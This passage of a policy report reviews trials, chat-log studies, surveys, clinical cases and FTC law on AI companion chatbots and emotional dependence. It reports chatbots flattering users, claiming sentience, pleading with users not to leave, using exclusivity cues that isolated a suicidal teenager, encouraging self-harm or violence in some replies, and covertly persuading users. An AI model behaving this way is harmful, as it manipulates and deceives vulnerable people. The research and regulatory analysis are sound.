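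An automated analysis classified about 14% of the engaging voice's messages as ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% for text. Fang and colleagues suspect that the voice sometimes cut people off before they had finished a thought, which would be more a technical fault than a social one. Still, the engaging voice had the better outcome on dependence, so a regulator who assumed that more boundary violations meant more dependence would have ranked the two products in the wrong order.

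The trial is best known for finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so the loneliness may have come first. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, with one participant reaching nearly 28, so the finding is also based on rather few heavy users.

Across all groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Their trial can be used to compare versions of ChatGPT, but not to determine whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

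Shi and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, report the shift in preferences behind their argument about path dependence. In the group with personal topics, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. The corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5% in the group with a free choice of topic, and negligible in the group with non-personal topics. The personal-topics group therefore had the largest shift towards confiding in AI, but scored lower on emotional dependence than the free-choice group. If a law treated this preference and emotional dependence as the same thing, a court could find either harm or improvement over the same period, depending on which was measured.

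### A month with warmer and colder versions of one model

Fang and colleagues changed the voice, the instructions and the topic. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) changed how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship, the behaviour companion laws focus on most. Most of the team came from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute.

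A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team trained a list of its own, called a steering vector, that captures the difference between replies that seek a relationship and replies that avoid one. Relationship-seeking here covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. While the model writes, the software changes its internal state from *h* to

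*h* + λ*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and λ sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At −1 it is cold and formal, and at +1 it is at its most intimate. Users cannot easily talk the model out of behaviour set in this way, as they can with written instructions, and the researchers can raise the dose in even steps as in a drug trial.

In the first trial, 2,028 British adults were randomly assigned to one of five doses. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional matters or British policy, and to use a model with or without access to their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

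Some effects grew with exposure and others shrank. All the figures below are points on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Course over the month |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the model | The lead of the warm versions over the cold ones fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | Rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood by the model | Fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions |
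| Reliance on the model | The lead of emotional over policy conversations grew from 7.2 points to 10.1 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | The lead of emotional over policy conversations grew from 4.2 points to 9.3 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | Warm versions led by 14.5 points, a gap that formed in the first week and then held steady |

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "liking" an experience and "wanting" more of it, a distinction from addiction research. People enjoyed the warm model less as the weeks passed, but became sadder about parting from it. They also felt less understood over time, whereas friends usually come to understand each other better even as the novelty of the friendship wears off.

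The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steady build-up. The extra rise with warmer versions was barely statistically significant.

A more practical test at the end let participants choose whether to spend time saying goodbye to the model. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once. On average, similar numbers of people said goodbye to warm and cold versions. Those who said goodbye to the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse afterwards (about 16%, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions).

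Using a warm version for a month also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points compared with using a cold version. In the trial where people had only a single conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This is some of the best evidence that repeated exposure matters. Both trials randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the trials, so the comparison between a month's use and a single conversation is less secure than the one between warm and cold.

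Kirk and colleagues then looked at individuals and found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, a profile they call a signal of "dependency formation". For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fitted this profile. Among people who also discussed emotional matters, it was one more for every 11. The profile describes the direction in which two ratings moved over four weeks and isn't a diagnosis. Many people who used the cold versions also fitted it.

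Warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People felt a little better just after talking to a warm version, and that benefit faded too. The group that discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than the group that discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other). But the emotional group was no worse off than people who had talked to the model once, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, without harming them directly.

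Attachment and the model's appeal both peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the most intimate version put people off. When the team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model corresponded to about λ = 0.28, and the trend was upwards. An output rule that caught only extravagant declarations of love would miss the moderate warmth to which people became most attached.

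Giving the model access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference, although participants clearly noticed it. It did move them about three points towards seeing the model as a friend. The warm versions seemed to remember more than they did, since even people whose model had no memory rated them as more personalised.

Both long trials found modest average effects over four weeks. Personal conversations were associated with lower dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial and with more reliance in the British one, but the trials made different comparisons. Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with a free choice of topic, which many people may have used to talk about themselves, while Kirk and colleagues compared them with conversations about British policy. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance also included acting on the model's advice, which can be sensible.

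### Sycophancy and the choice of comparison

The choice of comparison can greatly change what counts as an effect, as a prominent study of sycophancy in *Science* shows. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, describes the study and disputes how people have interpreted it. The researchers found that chatbots available in mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In several experiments, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise.

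Tappin accepts that the experiments measure the effect of more sycophancy compared with less, but objects to the larger conclusion that sycophantic AI harms people, because that depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who has quarrelled with a colleague might otherwise have complained to a spouse, who would probably have taken their side. The 49% figure comes from a comparison with advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, who had no reason to be kind. In one experiment, the non-sycophantic chatbot was not a neutral adviser, because it had instructions to regard the user's conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

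The same problem affects claims that chatbots help. Tappin cites an experiment in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities did not. So a chatbot may be good for someone who would otherwise have watched videos but bad for someone who would have phoned a friend. Tappin notes that researchers know little about which of these activities chatbots replace, and for whom.

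None of the trials described so far compares a month of using an AI companion with a month of whatever people would have done instead. This is a serious gap for a legislator considering a ban on companions or a limit on how long people may use them. Kirk and colleagues come closest with their single-conversation group, but they did not assign people to it at random.

The gap matters less for a rule about how a chatbot behaves. If a law forbids pleading with users who say goodbye, the operator will replace the plea with an ordinary goodbye, and De Freitas and colleagues compared exactly these two responses. Likewise, a rule against sycophancy would replace a flattering chatbot with a more candid one, so the right comparison is between two chatbots. The *Science* experiments roughly make this comparison, but the chatbot that condemned its users is a poor stand-in for a candid one because its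 harshness may account for part of the measured difference.

### Why small influences may not add up

The case for pattern rules often rests on an intuition that many small influences, each too weak to notice, will add up to a large one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

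Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If its effect had kept accumulating at the same rate, covert persuasion would have taken about 85 weeks to match one conversation.

The trial doesn't show why the covert effect was so small. The arguments may have been weak, or the subject may seldom have come up. Some early influence could also have worn off before the end, whereas the open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade. For assessing risk, the size of the overall effect matters more than the explanation. An operator that wanted to change opinions covertly would face the same obstacles, because users decide what to talk about. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments in which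 everyone must go through open persuasion probably exaggerate the danger to democracies.

Anyone who claims that a chatbot's influence accumulates has to measure the total effect, not infer it from the number of messages, because 200 slanted remarks may influence a user less than one frank argument.

Attachment may build up differently from political opinion. A user might go weeks without mentioning an economic policy, but a companion chatbot can be warm in every reply, so users are exposed to warmth far more often. The covert chatbot also pushed against what people already thought, and they could hear the other side from friends, newspapers and their own experience. Warmth usually gives users something they want, and a lonely person may have few other people to counter its influence.

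The British trial offers some support for these reasons to expect a difference. In that trial, intentions to seek companionship shifted after a month but not after a single conversation. After a month with a warm version, people also agreed more that AI can be conscious or feel pain, by 4.9 points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. Repeated conversations can evidently change some beliefs, at least when every session is relevant to them.

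The covert persuasion trial also does not show what happens when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a distrustful user. Such a chatbot has no resistance to overcome, because it reinforces what the user already suspects. Testing this directly would require a trial of several weeks in which some people use a chatbot that confirms their suspicions and others use one that gently questions them. Such a trial would be difficult to run ethically, because the people of most interest are those the chatbot might harm.

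### Warnings and reminders

Pointing out manipulation should help users if manipulation works best when they fail to notice it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that does this. A classifier checks each chatbot message for five dark patterns: sycophancy, bias towards a brand, human-like claims, harmful content and "sneaking", which means slipping in something the user did not ask for. When it finds one, an animated dog alerts the user. The tool is separate from the chatbot, so users do not have to rely on the chatbot's operator for the warning.

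In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns. One group had no help. Two groups received a briefing about the patterns beforehand, and two received alerts as the patterns appeared. Within each pair, one group also had to write a response to the prompts.

Without help, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations that the chatbot was steering them towards. With simple alerts, they followed 53.7%, and this was the only version that made a statistically significant difference. When people had to write a response to each alert, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably distinguishable from either of the other results. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the other versions.

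Participants could also flag messages that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any. They flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. Alerts changed what people did without making them report more manipulation, so Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. For regulators, it follows that user complaints are a poor measure of how manipulative a chatbot is, and that surveys of whether users noticed a warning are a poor measure of whether it worked.

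Two other trials tested warnings given before a political conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their minds, and in one study a further group also learned the model's specific motives. The intervention helped protect participants against persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed some people the chatbot's instructions and disclosed that it was meant to persuade them, which reduced its influence. They had deliberately chosen British policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier work, so there was an effect to reduce.

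These warnings all tell people something they did not know, that the chatbot has an aim of its own. A reminder that the chatbot is not human would repeat what the people Data & Society studied already knew. Most participants in the British trial did not believe that AI is truly conscious, yet the warm versions still increased their attachment. Such a reminder would probably make little difference to people who already accept the fact, though it might matter more to young children or to people who are losing touch with reality. A notice that told users "this app is designed to keep you talking" would be closer to the warnings tested in the trials.

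Break reminders interrupt a habit rather than correct a belief. The goodbye experiments give some reason to think they could help, because most of the people who kept writing had already said they wanted to leave, and a prompt from outside the conversation might help them do so without feeling rude. But a reminder also gives the user another occasion to say goodbye, and a companion that responds to goodbyes by trying to keep the user talking can do the same here. If the user returns to the chat to explain that it is time for a break, the reminder may even lengthen the session.

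Kirk and colleagues' design would suit a proper test of both kinds of reminder. Researchers could add them at random for a month and compare sadness at parting, time spent and contact with other people. A single-session trial would not be enough, because users may stop noticing a reminder after seeing it many times. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that repeated security warnings lose their effect, and that varying their appearance only slows the decline.

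## What chat logs, surveys and case reports show

The longest of these experiments lasted eight weeks. Some people exchange tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over several months, and researchers could not ethically assign anyone to do that. The evidence on such heavy use comes from chat logs, surveys and case reports, where researchers did not control who used the chatbot or how.

### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

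As a companion to the 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations from late 2024 onwards, without anyone reading them. Five broad classifiers checked for signs such as loneliness or dependence. If one detected a sign, narrower classifiers checked for particular behaviours by the user or the chatbot, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey".

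The study focused on users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. It compared a random sample of them with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The power users' conversations contained emotional cues more often on every measure. But among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers that detect these cues. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

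These figures are shares of each person's conversations. Each conversation received a yes or a no for each cue, so a conversation with one "honey" counted the same as one with fifty, and the results cannot show whether a behaviour built up during a conversation. They also overstate how emotional ChatGPT use generally is. In a preliminary comparison of 398,707 conversations, most cues were three to ten times as common in speech as in text.

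Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a voluntary survey in November 2024. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and power users were only slightly more likely to do so. The researchers could compare survey answers with chat logs for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their conversations, so the classifiers seem to detect something that users also report about themselves.

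### Suicidal talk and emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT as a whole:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
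| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures are based on different definitions, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how many such messages a person at risk sends.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that 0.15% of 900 million weekly users is 1.35 million people. It combines a percentage from October 2025 with a user count that OpenAI gave four months later in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Adding the rows together could also count people more than once, because some show more than one sign and OpenAI does not give the overlap.

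OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Because the signs are so rare, false alarms could account for much of the total. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up about two thirds of a reported share of 0.15%.

A weekly share also does not measure how long people remain in the group. Over a year, the share would still be 0.15% if the same users showed heightened attachment every week, but it would approach 8% if they were different users each week. The published figures fit either case. A small group with a lasting attachment is a more natural target for a pattern rule than a large group who each showed heightened attachment for one week.

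All of these figures describe users. For the chatbot's own replies, OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced those that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80% in real traffic. OpenAI does not give the rate before or after the update. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 2% or from 0.1% to 0.02%, and the difference would matter a lot to a regulator.

Broader definitions produce much larger numbers. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on general-purpose platforms. According to a *New York Times* story that Faisal summarises in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026), an internal OpenAI document puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Neither figure measures dependence. The life-advice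 figure, for example, would include someone who asks just once how to apologise to a friend.

### Logs of delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a chatbot encourages or helps to create a user's false beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

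The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label each message in the logs, using the three messages before it as context. In a test sample, its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

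After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. A message of romantic interest from either side predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues accept that romance may keep people talking, or that long conversations may give romance more time to develop.

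The spirals also extended across sessions. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average participant had about 250 conversations. Some users wrote elaborate messages to restore the personality and memory of "their" chatbot and pasted them into each new conversation. A ban on persistent memory would not have stopped this.

Other failures were visible in single replies, so a rule on individual outputs could cover them. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm (69 messages), the chatbots discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users wrote about violence towards others (82 messages), the chatbots encouraged the user in a third of cases, although one passage of the paper gives 17%.

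The study cannot show how common such spirals are or what causes them, because it includes only people who reported harm and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. If chatbots tell unharmed users just as often that their ideas are historic, such praise alone does not explain the harm to these 19 people. Suitable logs for comparison are scarce. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that existing collections of general chat logs do not capture the long conversations and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users.

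### Three kinds of self-described addiction

People who feel they use chatbots too much can explain what draws them back, which chat logs often don't show. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments written on 14 Reddit forums between the launch of ChatGPT and April 2025. They searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "dependence", and kept 334 entries in which people described their own addictive use.

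Shen and colleagues identified three types. In Escapist Roleplay (125 entries), people become absorbed in fictional worlds they create with the chatbot. In Pseudosocial Companion (86), they become attached to the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. In Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13), they compulsively pursue knowledge. The remaining entries did not clearly belong to a type. According to the researchers, in all three types a chatbot gives people exactly what they want with hardly any effort, which the researchers call the "AI Genie" phenomenon.

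Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Among those, 55% described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% conflict with work, study or other activities, 23% failed attempts to cut down and 19% distress when they could not use it. Difficulty managing emotions was about twice as common in the companion type (36%) as in the roleplay type (17%).

These differences affect which rule is suitable. Laws about exclusivity cues and pleas not to leave are aimed at attachment to a companion. The larger roleplay group more often described escape from real life, customisable stories and favourite fictional characters. A chatbot could say goodbye politely every time and still offer these users endless fiction. For them, a time limit they set themselves may be more useful than a rule about what the chatbot says.

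The operator can also apply emotional pressure outside the chat. Shen and colleagues quote Character.AI's account-deletion screen, which warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". A law that covers only the chatbot's messages would not apply to that warning.

Shen and colleagues regard their findings as evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon. Critics dispute this, and the study cannot settle the question because it searched for people who call themselves addicted, and nobody examined them or checked how much they used a chatbot. One person can also write several entries, so the number of entries doesn't show how many people wrote them. The study is more useful for showing that "too much chatbot use" covers several problems that may need different remedies.

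### What French teenagers and parents report

A survey with a broader sample can better show how common a behaviour is. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov questioned 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents of children that age for interface, a European think tank. The survey asked about general-purpose chatbots, AI companions, AI built into social media and voice assistants. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the results.

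Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but according to parents, 26% did. Parental controls are a weak safeguard if parents do not know their children use AI. About 16% of this age group regularly used AI companions, although most such services do not admit children under 13. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

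The survey also asked young people whether they spent more time on these tools than they would like. Of companion users, 59% said yes, as did 57% of those who used AI in social media and 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. Galissaire also reports that 92% said yes for at least one tool, a higher figure because a single yes about any tool was enough. Galissaire warns against treating these answers as evidence of addiction, and many people would also say they watch more television than they would like.

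Half of the regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. The gap between users and non-users must be somewhat wider, because the 38% includes the users. But the teenagers answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether the emotions or the companion use came first.

Another survey, by Ipsos BVA, covered 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. According to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, nearly half had used a chatbot to discuss intimate or personal matters. That is more than the 14% in the French survey, but the respondents were older on average and the survey counted anyone who had ever done this. About 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends, 61% for parents and 37% for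 a psychologist.

### Cases from clinics and the press

Case reports can document one person's experience in detail. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reports that her best friend later found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations, held over months, with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Rottenberg had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her parents, her best friend or her human therapist. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it.

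Rottenberg's mother believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from confiding in other people. The exchange as a whole may have taken the place of a conversation with someone who could have intervened. But Rottenberg might have told nobody even without the chatbot. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people in distress keep silent because they fear being a burden.

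The transcript contains plainer signs of such a mechanism in the case of Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues quote his family's testimony to the US Senate that the chatbot told him his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. This exclusivity cue discouraged him from relying on a person who might have helped. His family described it as part of a gradual change in which the chatbot became his closest confidant.

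Clinicians have begun to collect cases more systematically. Moore and colleagues cite a detailed case study of one person's delusions and a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Neither analysed the conversations, so they describe the patients as clinicians saw them but provide little information about what the chatbots did. Press reports often include long transcripts but no medical assessment.

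Researchers cannot calculate a rate of harm from such cases alone, however many they collect. They would also need to know how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm, and those people seldom contact a psychiatrist or a journalist. Because chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, some people who die by suicide will have been talking to one beforehand even if it had no influence on them. Cases also come to light more easily when someone finds the log, as Rottenberg's friend did.

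Case reports remain useful because they suggest what to test, such as whether safeguards still weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI had admitted they could. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long test conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. A regulator can check such a claim without deciding what caused any particular death.

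### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

The main difficulty with all this evidence is reverse causation. Chatbots may make people lonely or distressed, but people who already feel that way may also seek them out. Shen and colleagues review earlier studies that link problematic use to loneliness, social anxiety, low self-esteem and depression, all of which can begin long before someone starts using an app.

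Reverse causation alone could produce the French result, if teenagers who already feel bad are more likely to use AI companions. Suppose 380 of 1,000 teenagers have negative emotions every week, and 76 of them (20%) regularly use a companion, as do 76 of the other 620 (12%). Half of the companion users then have negative emotions every week, compared with 38% of the whole group, even though the app has not changed anyone's mood. These usage rates are invented, but they show that a modest difference in who chooses companions is enough.

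Following the same people over time helps separate cause from effect, because a cause has to come first. In the 28-day trial, Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their later conversations with ChatGPT. This supports the idea that loneliness leads to emotional use, but it does not rule out the reverse, and the two could reinforce each other.

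Phang and colleagues also followed the power users for up to three months. For each person and each cue, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations in which the cue appeared. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downwards, but those of a small group of users sloped upwards. Heavy users therefore do not usually become more emotionally involved over time. When involvement did grow, the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the chatbot's behaviour or something in the person's life, such as a bereavement or a break-up.

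The method may also have hidden some escalation. People entered the group on a day when their use was exceptionally high, so it was likely to fall afterwards. Those who had become attached before the study began might also show steady use. A better study would start when people first open an account and measure loneliness and use every few weeks. If heavier use predicted later loneliness among people who had been equally lonely before, the case against chatbots would be stronger, although an unmeasured event could still explain both.

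There is reason to regulate how companions behave even if they do not cause their users' distress. If distressed people are more likely to choose companions, an operator's users are more vulnerable than the general public, and manipulative messages reach the people least able to resist them.

In both the trials and the field data, heavier users tended to be lonelier. But when the British researchers randomly varied a chatbot's warmth, they detected no effect on loneliness, so warmth is probably not the main reason heavy users are lonely. The small average effects in the trials could also hide serious harm to a few people, because harm that rare would barely change the average. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week, a trial of 981 people would include one or two of them, and the British trial of 2,028 about three.

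## How consumer-protection law has judged manipulative design

A consumer-protection agency has to prove that a business misled its customers or interfered with their choices, not that chatbots make people lonely. The farewell experiments came closer to measuring this than to measuring loneliness. Agencies also have experience judging a whole series of steps, such as the screens a customer must click through to cancel a subscription.

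### Deception and unfairness in American law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has separate tests for deception and unfairness.

The FTC (2016) explained in a notice on advertising that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people do or decide about a product. The agency judges an advertisement by its "net impression", so a disclaimer in small print may not be enough to correct a false general message.

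The FTC defined unfairness in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress later wrote the definition into the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency said it was concerned with seller conduct that "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice, and that it would not second-guess people's purchases.

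One case cited in the statement involves a business that closely resembles a companion app. According to Quimbee's *In re Arthur Murray Studio of Washington, Inc*, a summary of the 1972 case, a dance studio used fake prizes, a fake dancing test and fake social clubs to attract students. Its staff collected personal facts to use against them and pressed them relentlessly to buy lessons costing thousands of dollars. The FTC's statement adds that teams of salesmen would not let customers leave the room until they had signed.

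The studio flattered people, used what they had confided, and pressed them to stay when they tried to leave. The harm came from the combination of these tactics. But the injury was easy to identify because people ended up with a signed contract and a large debt.

### Applying the tests to a chatbot's plea

When De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to companion apps, one of the replies they recorded was: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" If the FTC brought a case over this reply, the operator would struggle to substantiate the implied claim that the app needs the user. The operator would answer that reasonable adults know they are talking to software, especially if the app tells them so.

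Materiality is also uncertain. Manipulative replies changed people's behavior in the experiments, but many participants seem to have stayed out of politeness, not because they believed the chatbot needed them. The hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people longest, and it is even harder to call deceptive because the chatbot can make it true by saying something.

Fixed advertising is easier to challenge. Replika promotes itself as the "AI companion who cares", according to a report on companion chatbots and EU law by the French law clinic DIGILAW Clinique at SciencesPo and the European consumer organisation BEUC. Character.AI once advertised "AI that feels alive". An agency could argue that such slogans, combined with the chatbot's claims to have feelings, create a false net impression.

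Deception is also easier to show when the chatbot is selling something. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues for a ban on undisclosed promotion in companion conversations, because users reasonably believe that they are in a relationship and not a market. Figueroa concedes that the loss from any one message may look trivial, but argues that the damage appears at scale. The sums are not always small, however, and one man spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend.

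The main difficulty under the unfairness test is showing injury. According to the FTC's statement, emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". The most effective farewell in the experiments kept users about 80 seconds longer. The agency accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and a million users who each lost 80 seconds would together lose about 22,000 hours a day. But the agency would still have to show that the time was a loss, since some users may have been glad to stay.

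In a footnote, the FTC says it might also consider emotional effects in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, and it compares this with the law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. A user who paid for months of a subscription under emotional pressure would have a stronger claim than one who only stayed another minute.

An operator would also argue that users can avoid the injury by closing the app, since the only obstacle is the discomfort of ignoring a chatbot that seems upset. That argument is weaker when the user is a child or in a crisis, because the FTC regards undue influence over highly susceptible people as unfair. It gives the example of promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

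The comparison of harms and benefits favours the agency, because users would keep nearly everything they value about a companion if a ban on pleading made it say an ordinary goodbye instead.

### Amazon's six clicks

In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription service. Customers could join with one or two clicks, but the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) describes a cancellation process that required at least six on a computer. Amazon called it "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. From the home page, the shortest route was:

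| Click | Result |
|---|---|
| "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in a column of the account menu | Opened the membership page |
| "Manage Membership" | Showed three options, with ending the membership last |
| "End Membership" | Opened a page about the customer's "journey with Prime", with links to shopping, films and music |
| "Continue to Cancel" | Opened a page of alternative prices and warnings about lost benefits |
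| "Continue to Cancel" | Opened a page with five choices, including a pause |
| "End Now" | Ended the membership |

Most of the other buttons and links took customers out of the process without cancelling their membership. Customers who reached the last page had seen the offer of a reminder four times and the offer to keep their membership three times. On a phone, the process took at least eight clicks.

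A company may reasonably remind departing customers of what they will lose, or offer them a discount. The FTC objected to the sequence of these steps, which made customers repeat again and again that they wanted to leave. A chatbot that keeps pressing users to stay works in much the same way, including by appealing to a shared past.

The FTC also had evidence of the effect. Amazon measured the success of the cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented. It had figures for how many people clicked "End Membership" and then did not cancel, and for how many of those used no Prime services in the next 30 days. The public complaint redacts the percentages, but the second measure is useful because someone who stays and watches a film may have changed their mind, while someone who stays and uses nothing probably gave up or thought the cancellation had gone through.

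A similar measure would work for chatbots. An operator could count how many of the users who stay after a plea say goodbye again within a few messages. In the farewell experiment, most of those who kept writing did. A high share would suggest that the plea had delayed people without changing their minds.

*FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) quotes a September 2025 ruling that Amazon broke the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which regulates online subscriptions, by collecting customers' billing details before telling them Prime's terms. Images of the checkout pages proved the order of events, and the judge held that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. The law also requires cancellation to be "simple". The evidence conflicted on whether Prime's six-click process met that requirement, so the judge left the question for trial, and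 the court never decided it.

Amazon settled the FTC's case over Prime enrollment and cancellation on the fourth day of trial, after its argument that the law was too vague had already failed, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). That failure is somewhat encouraging for drafters of chatbot rules, although a court has more basis for interpreting "simple" cancellation than it would for interpreting "healthy" attachment.

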